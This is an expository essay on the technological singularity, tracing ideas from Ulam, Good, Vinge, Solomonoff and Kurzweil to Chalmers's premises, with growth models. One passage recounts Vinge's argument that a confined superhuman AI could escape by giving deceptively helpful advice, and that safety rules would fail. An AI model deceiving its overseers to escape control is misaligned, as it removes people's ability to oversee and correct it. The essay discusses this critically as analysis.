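# Hawking's and Musk's AI warnings and the idea of a technological singularity

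## The claims behind the word "singularity"

The physicist Stephen Hawking told an interviewer in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that Elon Musk, head of the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, said that October that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". Such warnings draw on the older idea of a technological singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and people can no longer predict or understand events.

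### Three claims under one name

Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). One of them, the moment when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow, is nearly the reverse of the usual meaning. Most uses, however, fall into three groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, separated the same three in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI.

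The acceleration claim is that technical progress keeps speeding up because inventions help people make further inventions. The explosion claim is that AI able to improve AI will set off an intelligence explosion, the statistician I. J. Good's term for machines designing ever better machines at a rising pace. The unpredictability claim is that people will be unable to predict or understand what happens once machines surpass them.

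Yudkowsky gives each of the three claims a modest and a strong form. The modest claim about acceleration is only that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict roughly when a given invention will arrive. The modest claim about an intelligence explosion is that smarter minds can make minds smarter still. The strong claim is that each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits. The modest claim about unpredictability is that the future will be far stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about it, because predicting a superhuman mind would require being as intelligent as that mind.

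The modest forms of these claims support one another, but the strong forms conflict. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Extending it past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict the computers of 2099, for example, contradicts the strong unpredictability claim, which rules out such forecasts. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, under which progress would by then be much faster than Moore's law predicts.

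A simple model of Sandberg's shows how machines could overtake people without any acceleration. Suppose human intelligence stays at 100 on some scale, while machines start at 10 and gain 10 points every decade. The machines match people after nine decades and are ahead after ten. The acceleration claim is false here and there has been no explosion, yet people still live beside minds they may be unable to predict. Onlookers might well believe they had seen an explosion. Sandberg, following Yudkowsky, suggests that people are bad at telling apart levels of intelligence far below their own, so they could miss a steady climb until the machines crossed the fairly narrow human range.

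Conversely, progress could accelerate for a long time without ever producing a superhuman machine. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, did not count this as a singularity. He thought it would bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also takes Good's intelligence explosion as the core sense of the word. He treats rapid change with unpredictable consequences as a loose sense, and growth to infinity as a very strict one.

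### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks. A program might prove theorems better than any mathematician and still fall short of AGI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes this point in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, saying that AI is very good at coding and mathematical proofs but much less good at commonsense reasoning.

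Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental tasks. Chalmers proposes that "far" mean at least the gap between a mouse and the most intelligent human. He acknowledges that this assumes intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, which not everyone accepts. He does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. Vinge similarly distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

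Recursive self-improvement is AI making better AI, which is then better at making AI. Ordinary toolmaking lacks that second step. Programmers have long used software to write software, but a program that helps them write faster code does not thereby become better at improving itself. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) adopt the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, a system gets better at its task by a fixed method, and the gains shrink over time. In strong self-improvement, the method of improving gets better too. They also describe recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process, and the singularity as the supposed end state.

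An AI system can keep improving itself without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose its first round of self-improvement adds 10 points of ability, the next round 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every round makes the system better, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. This is a case of diminishing returns, in which each further unit of effort yields less improvement than the last. The length of each round, called the generation time, also matters. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes loops in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay because it only requires training a new model, while the production loop has the longest because it requires building factories.

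Evidence for an explosion would therefore have to show successive AI systems doing more of the AI research themselves, with gains that hold up or grow from one generation to the next and generation times that do not lengthen enough to cancel them. Showing that AI systems contribute to the research would not be enough. Vinge also described how an explosion could fail to occur. If the brain turned out to be vastly more powerful than the computers of 1993, he expected growth in hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate increasingly complex design work.

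### Linear, exponential and faster than exponential

Much of the argument depends on what kind of growth is meant. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and grow for six steps.

| Kind of growth | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Faster than exponential | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | infinite |

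Linear growth adds the same amount at each step. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, here 100%, so the doubling time stays the same. In the bottom row the percentage itself rises, from 20% to 25%, 33%, 50% and then 100%. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, with the first taking three steps, the next one and a half, and the next three quarters, so infinitely many doublings fit into six steps. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, growth that reaches infinity at a definite date. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, however steep it becomes. The bottom row nevertheless lags behind the other two until shortly before the end.

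One equation, which Sandberg discusses for the growth of knowledge, yields all three rows:

X′(t) = g · X(t)^φ

Here X is the amount of knowledge, X′ the rate at which it grows, g a constant, and φ (phi) a measure of how much existing knowledge helps people or machines to find more. If φ is 0, existing knowledge makes no difference and growth is linear. If φ is between 0 and 1, knowledge grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly above 1, knowledge becomes infinite in finite time. The bottom row of the table has a φ of 2.

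Some economists rule out values above 1 because they imply infinite knowledge in finite time, which is impossible. Sandberg considers this too hasty. A model may describe growth well for a long time, then stop applying before the date at which it predicts infinity, when some factor outside the model takes over. On this view, the infinity is an idealisation, useful as a sign that some change of regime must come first.

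In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a faster-than-exponential curve to 24 estimates of past human population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematician Sarah Hart (2026), in *News just in*, explains that people differ from bacteria in a dish, which double at regular intervals, because people can think. In models of this kind, more people make more inventions, and the inventions allow the Earth to support more people. The curve's doubling time fell from about 30 years in 1960 to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025, according to Amanda Shendruk (2026) in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The curve matched the real population well until the 1990s, but the population then grew more slowly than the curve predicted. As the date approached, there were about 8.3 billion people, according to TechSpot's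 *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The population scientist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the precise day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

So even two thousand years of good fit did not guarantee that the growth would continue. An impression of steepness is even weaker evidence. Seth notes that from any point on an exponential curve, the part ahead looks impossibly steep and the part behind looks flat, so feeling that we are at a turning point does not show that we have reached one. Showing that progress is faster than exponential would require measurements of a doubling time that keeps getting shorter.

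### A word from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or stops behaving regularly. The usual example is 1/x, which is 10 when x is 0.1, 100 when x is 0.01, and undefined when x is 0. The bottom row of the table has such a singularity at step 6.

In physics, "singularity" refers to a breakdown of spacetime, the combined structure of space and time in Einstein's theory of gravity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), the most widely accepted criterion is a path that cannot be continued, so that a traveller on it would reach the end of spacetime after a finite time. Hawking was among the physicists who predicted such paths in the 1960s. A black hole, a region from which not even light can escape, typically contains a singularity at its centre. Many physicists think Einstein's theory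 fails there, while others expect to find real phenomena of a radically new kind.

Vinge took the word from black holes. In a 1983 magazine article, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* gives as its earliest citation, he foresaw a turning point in history that people could no more see past than they can see into the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He chiefly borrowed the failure of understanding, not the idea of infinity, and ten years later he described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". Few if any proponents believe that a singularity requires something to become infinite, but Sandberg complains that some people assume it does and dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. The comparison is also loose because no signal returns from inside a black hole, whereas people who lived through a technological singularity could still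 watch events, even if they could not foresee them or make sense of them.

### What might pass human comprehension

"Beyond human understanding" can describe the course of events, the inner workings of a machine, or the results a machine produces, and each of these claims requires different evidence.

A record of forecasts is the obvious evidence for whether the course of events is becoming unpredictable. If well-informed people's probabilistic forecasts get steadily worse as AI becomes more capable, the unpredictability claim gains support. A single surprising event is weak evidence, since history was full of surprises before computers. Vinge's evidence was that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", but this is evidence about the writers' confidence. Predictability also depends on what one is trying to predict. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim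 with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. He argues that to know where it would move, one would have to play at its level. That is true of the moves, but a spectator who could not have predicted any of them could still have bet safely on Deep Blue against a casual player. Some outcomes are predictable even when the steps towards them are not, and historians often explain events that nobody foresaw.

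A system is opaque if people cannot read its inner workings as reasons or steps. A modern language model consists largely of billions of numbers that a training process adjusts automatically. Researchers would have evidence of opacity if, with full access to those numbers, they could not predict how the model would behave in an unfamiliar case or find the cause of something it had already done. A small network that sorts photographs can also be hard to read, so opacity alone does not show that machines have surpassed people in intelligence.

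A result is verified but not understood when people know it is correct but no one can explain why. An example could be a mathematical proof written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Showing that a result is of this kind would require a check that does not depend on trusting the system that produced it, and a serious but failed attempt by specialists to explain it. The length of the attempt matters, because experts who cannot explain a proof after a month may be able to explain it ten years later.

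Evidence that people can't understand how a machine works doesn't show that they can't understand its results, or vice versa. An opaque machine can produce a result that anyone can follow, such as a three-line proof. A short, readable program can search through a billion cases and return a correct answer that nobody can explain except by saying that the search found it.

### Believing in a singularity and fearing it

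None of the three claims is about whether the outcome would be good. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion, and an end to the human race among the dangers. Vinge thought human extinction possible but also described a future that would fulfil many of humanity's happiest dreams. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book made the idea widely known, looks forward to the singularity. Rollo Carpenter, who created the conversation program Cleverbot, told the BBC that people cannot know whether a machine more intelligent than they are would help, ignore or destroy them, though he was betting on a good result.

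An intelligence explosion would support Hawking's warning only if the resulting machines would act against human interests and people would be unable to stop them. People can also fear AI without believing in any kind of singularity. The loss of millions of jobs, another concern in the BBC's article, would require only machines that do those particular jobs well and cheaply.

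## 1958 to 2005: Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to design the first electronic computers, died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), which included one sentence about a conversation with him on the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

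Ulam does not date the conversation, say which man used the word "singularity", or mention intelligent machines. Vinge, who quoted the sentence in 1993, thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, which would make the remark a version of the acceleration claim. The phrase "essential singularity" may have its mathematical meaning here, a point near which a function varies so wildly that it comes as close as one likes to every possible value. Ulam also likened von Neumann's way of forecasting history to analytic continuation, a method of extending a function beyond the region where its values are known, which breaks down at a singularity. Ulam found most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War amazingly correct, but von Neumann also expected another calamity almost immediately after the war, and it did not come.

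### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good brought machines into the argument in a 1959 research report for IBM, where he predicted an "explosion" once people had a machine good enough to design a better one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested how people might build such a machine. He thought the main problem was to build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors had human form for only about the last million years. A machine with a baby's potential might therefore cost many times as much as the lizard machine, while one with the potential of the baby Isaac Newton would cost only a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

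The version that later writers quote comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Its steps are these:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
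5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The third step follows fairly well from the first two, but Good compares the machine with any single person, whereas large teams design computers. A machine that outdid every engineer separately might not outdo all of them together. The fourth step needs much more support than Good gives it, because a better designer also has the harder task of improving on a better machine.

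Suppose the percentage gain in each round is proportional to the designer's ability divided by the difficulty of the task, and the first round yields a 10% improvement. If each round makes the next one 10% harder, difficulty rises as fast as ability and the gain stays at 10%. If each round makes the next one only 5% harder, the percentage gains grow. If each round makes the next one 50% harder, the gains shrink to 7%, then 5%, then 4%, and the machines level off about 40% above the first one. Machines design better machines in all three cases, so the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't determine which case is the real one. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky calls the missing quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability is gained by using existing ability to make better minds.

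Good argued that machines would not stop at the human level. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that people could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. His argument supports one step beyond human ability but leaves open how many more would follow.

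Good had meant less by "explosive" in 1962. A note to that essay defines the word as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", and a single large jump in the speed of research would meet that definition. Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. He suggested that a brain with too many neurons might run into problems of organisation that it could not overcome, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. He thought a ceiling was unlikely, but he presented this as a bet.

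In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) raises a different objection to the fourth step. He argues that present AI systems improve at objectives that people set for them, while the great discontinuities in science came from new concepts. He asks what objective a machine could have optimised to get from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. In his view, anyone who predicts an explosion has to explain how optimisation could keep producing such changes of framework at a rising pace. His objection shows that the prediction lacks a worked-out mechanism, though it does not prove that none exists.

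The proviso in the fifth step is partly circular. People would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, but they could rely on its advice only if it were already docile. Good does not explain how to make it docile. Vinge complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway without pursuing "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

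Good had recognized the danger in the 1959 report, which named utopia and the extermination of the human race as possible outcomes. Yet he opened the 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He valued such a machine at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of the economist John Maynard Keynes's value, but added that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

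In 1962 Good guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. Both predictions were wrong, but his description of the machine was more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn by positive and negative reinforcement and handle ordinary language well, although he also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect its neurons.

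### Solomonoff's example

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985), one of the founders of AI research, tried to calculate how fast an intelligence explosion might go. He considered a growing population of machines instead of a single one, which avoids the difficulty about teams. He noted that training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive, but people could copy its memory to others cheaply. Once one machine matched a human scientist, he thought it would take little more than ten years to build 10,000 duplicates, a workforce comparable to all the world's computer scientists.

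The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a simplified version of Solomonoff's model. Suppose that AI systems take over the research that makes computers faster. When computing speed doubles, these artificial researchers work twice as fast, so they reach the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

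2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each doubling takes half the time remaining before the four-year mark, so the model has a finite-time singularity. The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half and the twentieth about two minutes, after which computers would be a million times as fast as at the start.

The calculation assumes that machines do all the research and that each doubling requires exactly as much work as the one before. It also assumes that faster thinking is all the research needs, so that nobody has to wait for a factory, an experiment or more money, and that no physical limit stops computers from getting faster. Changing these assumptions changes the result in different ways:

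| Change to the example | Length of successive doublings, in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | Infinity after 4 years |
| Each doubling needs 50% more work than the last | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 … | Infinity after 8 years |
| Each doubling needs twice as much work as the last | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | Exponential growth |
| Every doubling also needs three months in a factory | 2.25, 1.25, 0.75, 0.5 … | Approaches four doublings a year, but never infinity |

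So the example still works if difficulty increases somewhat, but not if each generation involves a fixed delay, however short. Ord says that infinite growth in a finite time requires the generation time to fall towards zero quickly enough. He credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with discovering that speeds need not double each time. If the second generation of machines is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times and the fourth sixteen times, the generation times still add up to a finite total, about 3.3 years when the first takes two. If those generations are only two, three and four times as fast as the first, the total grows without limit. Economists and AI researchers have since built such assumptions into more detailed growth equations to study whether self-improvement would speed up or stall.

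Solomonoff's original model has two equations. Let c be the size of the research community, counting people and machines, with the human community as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, R the rate of spending on machines, and A a constant:

c′ = R · x

x′ / x = A · c

By the first equation, the community grows faster when people spend more or when computing is cheaper. By the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. A community twice as large would halve it every two. Combining the equations gives

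c′ = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, its square dominates, so the community grows like the bottom row of the growth table in the previous section, where φ is 2. Lower spending delays the infinity, but less than proportionally. If a year's budget would buy, at the starting price, as much capacity as the whole human community has, the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half.

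Solomonoff then guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would have cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million after forty years. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" about 11 years later, around 2036. In an afterthought, he wrote that the hardware for one brain might cost three to ten times what he had assumed. But he might have overestimated the size of machine needed to match the scientists by at least as much, since the parts of one machine share information far better than people do by talking.

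Like Sandberg after him, he took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop holding before that date. He considered the continued fall in the cost of computing the critical assumption, because past falls had depended on radically new inventions, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more such inventions would follow.

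Research at the time also gave little support to the idea that machines could improve themselves. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several subjects but could not devise good rules of thumb for itself. Solomonoff considered a machine that could usefully work on improving itself a future milestone. He expected a general theory to come first, and thought that might take anywhere from one to 50 years.

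He wrote that if the research community became a hundred times larger, people might face a century's worth of advances, from relativity and aeroplanes to lasers and computers, in a single year. He hoped that intelligent machines would explain each new technology in terms people could follow. If a technology was beyond human understanding, he thought people would be foolish to use it.

### Vinge's limit on prediction

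In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vernor Vinge calls his January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it, he compared the singularity to a black hole and, as Klainerman quotes him, predicted that people would soon create "intelligences greater than our own". Klainerman traces today's warnings of human extinction to this article, although Good's 1959 report already contained such a warning.

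The 1993 essay gives the fuller argument. Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Engineers might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up".
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists might improve the human brain.

He was confident partly because there were several routes, so a failure on one would not block the others. But the routes are less independent than they seem, because by his own account the first three depend largely on better computer hardware.

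Vinge also based his forecast on hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades. He expected superhuman intelligence within 30 years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for the previous 30 years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. That period has not yet ended, unlike those in Good's forecasts.

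Although the trend was steady, nobody knew how far hardware had to go to match the brain. Vinge reported on a 1992 workshop whose participants disagreed about the brain's computing power. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of it. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would catch up in ten to 40 years. Others suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally believed, so the gap might be a factor of ten billion. With a doubling every two years, closing the smaller gap would take 20 years and the larger one about 66. Vinge also expected the software to need much trial and error, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain.

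Vinge based his expectation of an abrupt change on a comparison with animals. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because a species has to try its solutions out in the world. Humans can imagine the results of an action before taking it, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would, he argued, create a world as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, might come within the next century.

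The analogy supports a change of pace better than it supports a limit on prediction. Vinge based that limit on a gap in understanding between minds of different quality. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University has archived, he compared the event to the rise of humans within the animal kingdom and said things were "completely unknowable beyond that point". But in the essay he expected superhuman minds to communicate at rates far beyond speech or writing, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow and shrink with the problem before them. He evidently thought people could predict at least some general features of the world beyond that point.

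One contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* used the animal comparison against the strong claim, arguing that ants cannot understand human thought but may still predict some human behaviour. People might likewise draw simple conclusions about beings far above them, the contributor argued. Philosophers later took up the underlying question of whether any thought is beyond human understanding.

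Vinge also listed signs that the singularity was approaching. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving the truly productive jobs to an ever smaller elite. New ideas would also spread faster. When he began writing, a radical idea took decades to become familiar, but by 1993 it seemed to take about 18 months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. He thought the decisive event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, perhaps while they were adjusting settings on a previously unresponsive model.

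Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent it. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a law against them would only ensure that someone else got there first. He also doubted that a superhuman machine could be confined, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A day for the masters would be more than 2,700 years for the prisoner, who would have time to devise advice that seemed helpful but led to the prisoner's freedom. He thought that building rules into the machine would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals. These arguments depend on competition or on a very large difference in speed, so they are weaker where rivals can agree on limits or where the difference is small.

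Vinge wrote more about a gentler path, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He expected building on human minds to be easier than constructing one from nothing. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, better tools for joint work, and use of the internet as a combined human and machine system. He had hoped this path would be clearly safer but concluded it was not, because amplified individuals would form an elite and humans have evolved to treat competition as deadly, whereas a newly designed mind might be more benign.

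### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil gave the acceleration claim its most detailed form. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that technology, like biological evolution, progresses exponentially because it uses the products of each stage to create the next. For example, engineers design new computers using existing ones. In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he described a second feedback loop: as a process such as computing becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, which raises the rate of exponential growth. By his figures, the computing power that a dollar buys took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years in the middle and about one year at the end.

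Because the doubling time falls, this growth is faster than exponential. Moore's law covers only part of the period, since it concerns transistors on chips. Kurzweil treated chips as the fifth in a series of technologies, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each improved slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared its limits, which increased the pressure to find a replacement. He expected another technology to follow the chip in the same way.

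The law led him to two dates. In 2029, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects an AI to match people at everything they can do, which would make it an AGI. By 2045 he expects people to have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines, which he calls the Singularity. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). His curve has no break or bend at 2045. He chose the date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing, and a threshold of a million times would have given an earlier date.

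Kurzweil also rejected the literal infinity that the word "singularity" suggests. In an exchange with Vinge and Moravec that Ord cites, he wrote that it was hard to explain "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". He preferred an equation in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its amount multiplied by the logarithm of that amount. The logarithm rises so slowly that knowledge never becomes infinite. It grows doubly exponentially, which means that the exponent itself grows exponentially. An example is the sequence 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, in which each number is the square of the one before. Such growth soon exceeds any ordinary exponential. Kurzweil saw the singularity as a period of change so fast that it would look like a rupture in human history.

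Kurzweil's most quoted figure is much less secure than his figures for computing, because he could measure the price of computing but had no comparable measure of progress in general. He claimed that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, because the rate doubles every ten years. *How Much Progress?*, a post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), calculates that this means growth of 7% a year and concludes that Kurzweil must be wildly wrong. The claim is hard to accept because, if total human progress doubled every decade, the 1990s would have added as much as everything from the first stone tools to 1990.

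In *Appendix L*, Michael Bess objects that nobody could sustain such growth in practice. He takes up Kurzweil's claim that the achievements of the twentieth century amounted to 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that people would repeat them in 14 years and then again in seven. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, as in Solomonoff's example, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil's law does not require the intervals to keep halving. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, successive blocks of 20 years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals shrink more and more slowly and their sum has no limit, so progress never becomes infinite on a particular date. Bess's practical objection still stands, because people would have to live through and pay for each repetition, and the law does not show how they could.

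### Modis's flattening curves and Allen's complexity brake

Kurzweil supported the wider law with a graph of milestones from the beginnings of life to the personal computer. It plots the time between each event and the next against how long ago the event happened, and the points fall close to a straight line leading down to the present. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had collected many of these milestones for his 2002 article, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. He came to think Kurzweil's use of them was mistaken, partly because the compilers had chosen the events subjectively.

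The way events are selected can produce the line. If someone picks one important event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to 10 years ago, each gap is nine-tenths of the age of the event before it, and the points lie on a perfect line whatever the real pace of history. People tend to choose events in roughly this way because they know recent times in more detail. A scholar in 1500 could have drawn a similar graph with the line leading down to 1500. Kurzweil responded to the criticism about selection by combining 15 lists from different sources, which guards against the quirks of a single compiler but not against a bias towards recent events that all the compilers share.

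Modis's other objection was that growth curves flatten. The growth of populations and products often follows a logistic curve, which begins like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. The table compares exponential growth with a logistic curve that has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
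| Logistic | 1 | 4 | 16 | 60 | 204 | 506 | 804 |

Until about step 6, only very accurate measurements could distinguish the two curves. Modis fitted both to 13 sets of milestones, judged that the logistic fit better, and concluded that the rate of change had already reached its maximum and would fall.

Kurzweil accepted that progress in individual technologies levels off, since his law has a new technology taking over as the old one nears its limits. He and Modis disagreed about whether progress across the whole series levels off too, and data from before any such slowdown cannot settle that. Rapid advances in AI during the 2020s fit poorly with Modis's forecast of a general slowdown, but AI is only one technology, and his forecast was about the overall pace of change.

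Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a more specific objection in 2011. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article for *MIT Technology Review*, he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves pointed out that the law of accelerating returns describes past progress and, unlike a physical law, may stop holding. A singularity would also require software as capable as a human mind, not just faster hardware. Allen and Greaves thought that writing such software required a detailed scientific understanding of how the brain produces thought.

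Allen and Greaves expected a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next advance, and the more complicated their theories become. Understanding therefore grows more slowly, even while computers get faster. They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

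Kurzweil replied a few days later in the same magazine with *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He compared his law to the physics of gases, in which each molecule moves unpredictably but the gas as a whole obeys precise laws. Single inventions might likewise be unpredictable while their combined effect on the cost of computing followed a smooth curve. He also denied that software lagged behind hardware. He cited an estimate that between 1988 and 2003 computers had become 43 million times faster at solving one standard planning problem. Better processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

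He argued against the complexity brake on the grounds that the brain's design has to fit into the human genome. He calculated that the genome, after compression, holds about 50 million bytes of information, perhaps half of it about the brain. That is less than many computer programs contain. The brain's trillions of connections must therefore come from a limited set of patterns repeated many times, which scientists could hope to understand.

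The comparison with gases is weak, because physicists can derive the gas laws from the behaviour of molecules, while nobody has derived the law of accelerating returns from the behaviour of inventors. The planning problem shows that algorithms can improve very quickly, but only on a task that people had already defined exactly. The argument from the genome limits the length of the instructions for building a brain, but doesn't show how hard the resulting brain is to understand. Those instructions also work through years of growth and experience, and a short set of rules can produce behaviour that takes far longer to explain than the rules take to write down.

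Later events nevertheless undermined Allen's central assumption. AI companies built today's language models by training large artificial neural networks on text, without first working out how the brain thinks. Good had expected this in 1965, when he suggested that a network could learn the meanings of words much as a child does, without its builders solving all the problems of semantics. Solomonoff had also written that people need not know how the unconscious mind works to emulate it. But Kurzweil's reply had relied on studying the brain too, so the success of training does not confirm his account of how human-level machines would arrive. The brake may also still apply, because AI research could itself become harder with each advance. A machine that took over the research would then meet the same resistance.

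## 2010 to 2014: the argument stated in premises

Good's argument assumes that machines would become better designers faster than design became harder, but Good never stated this as a separate assumption. Chalmers did so in 2010, when he restated the argument as a list of premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, expressed the same issue as a formula in his book *Superintelligence* and added two claims about the goals of intelligent machines.

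### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers writes AI for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for superintelligence. His premises are:

1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, so he is much more cautious about dates than Vinge or Kurzweil. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

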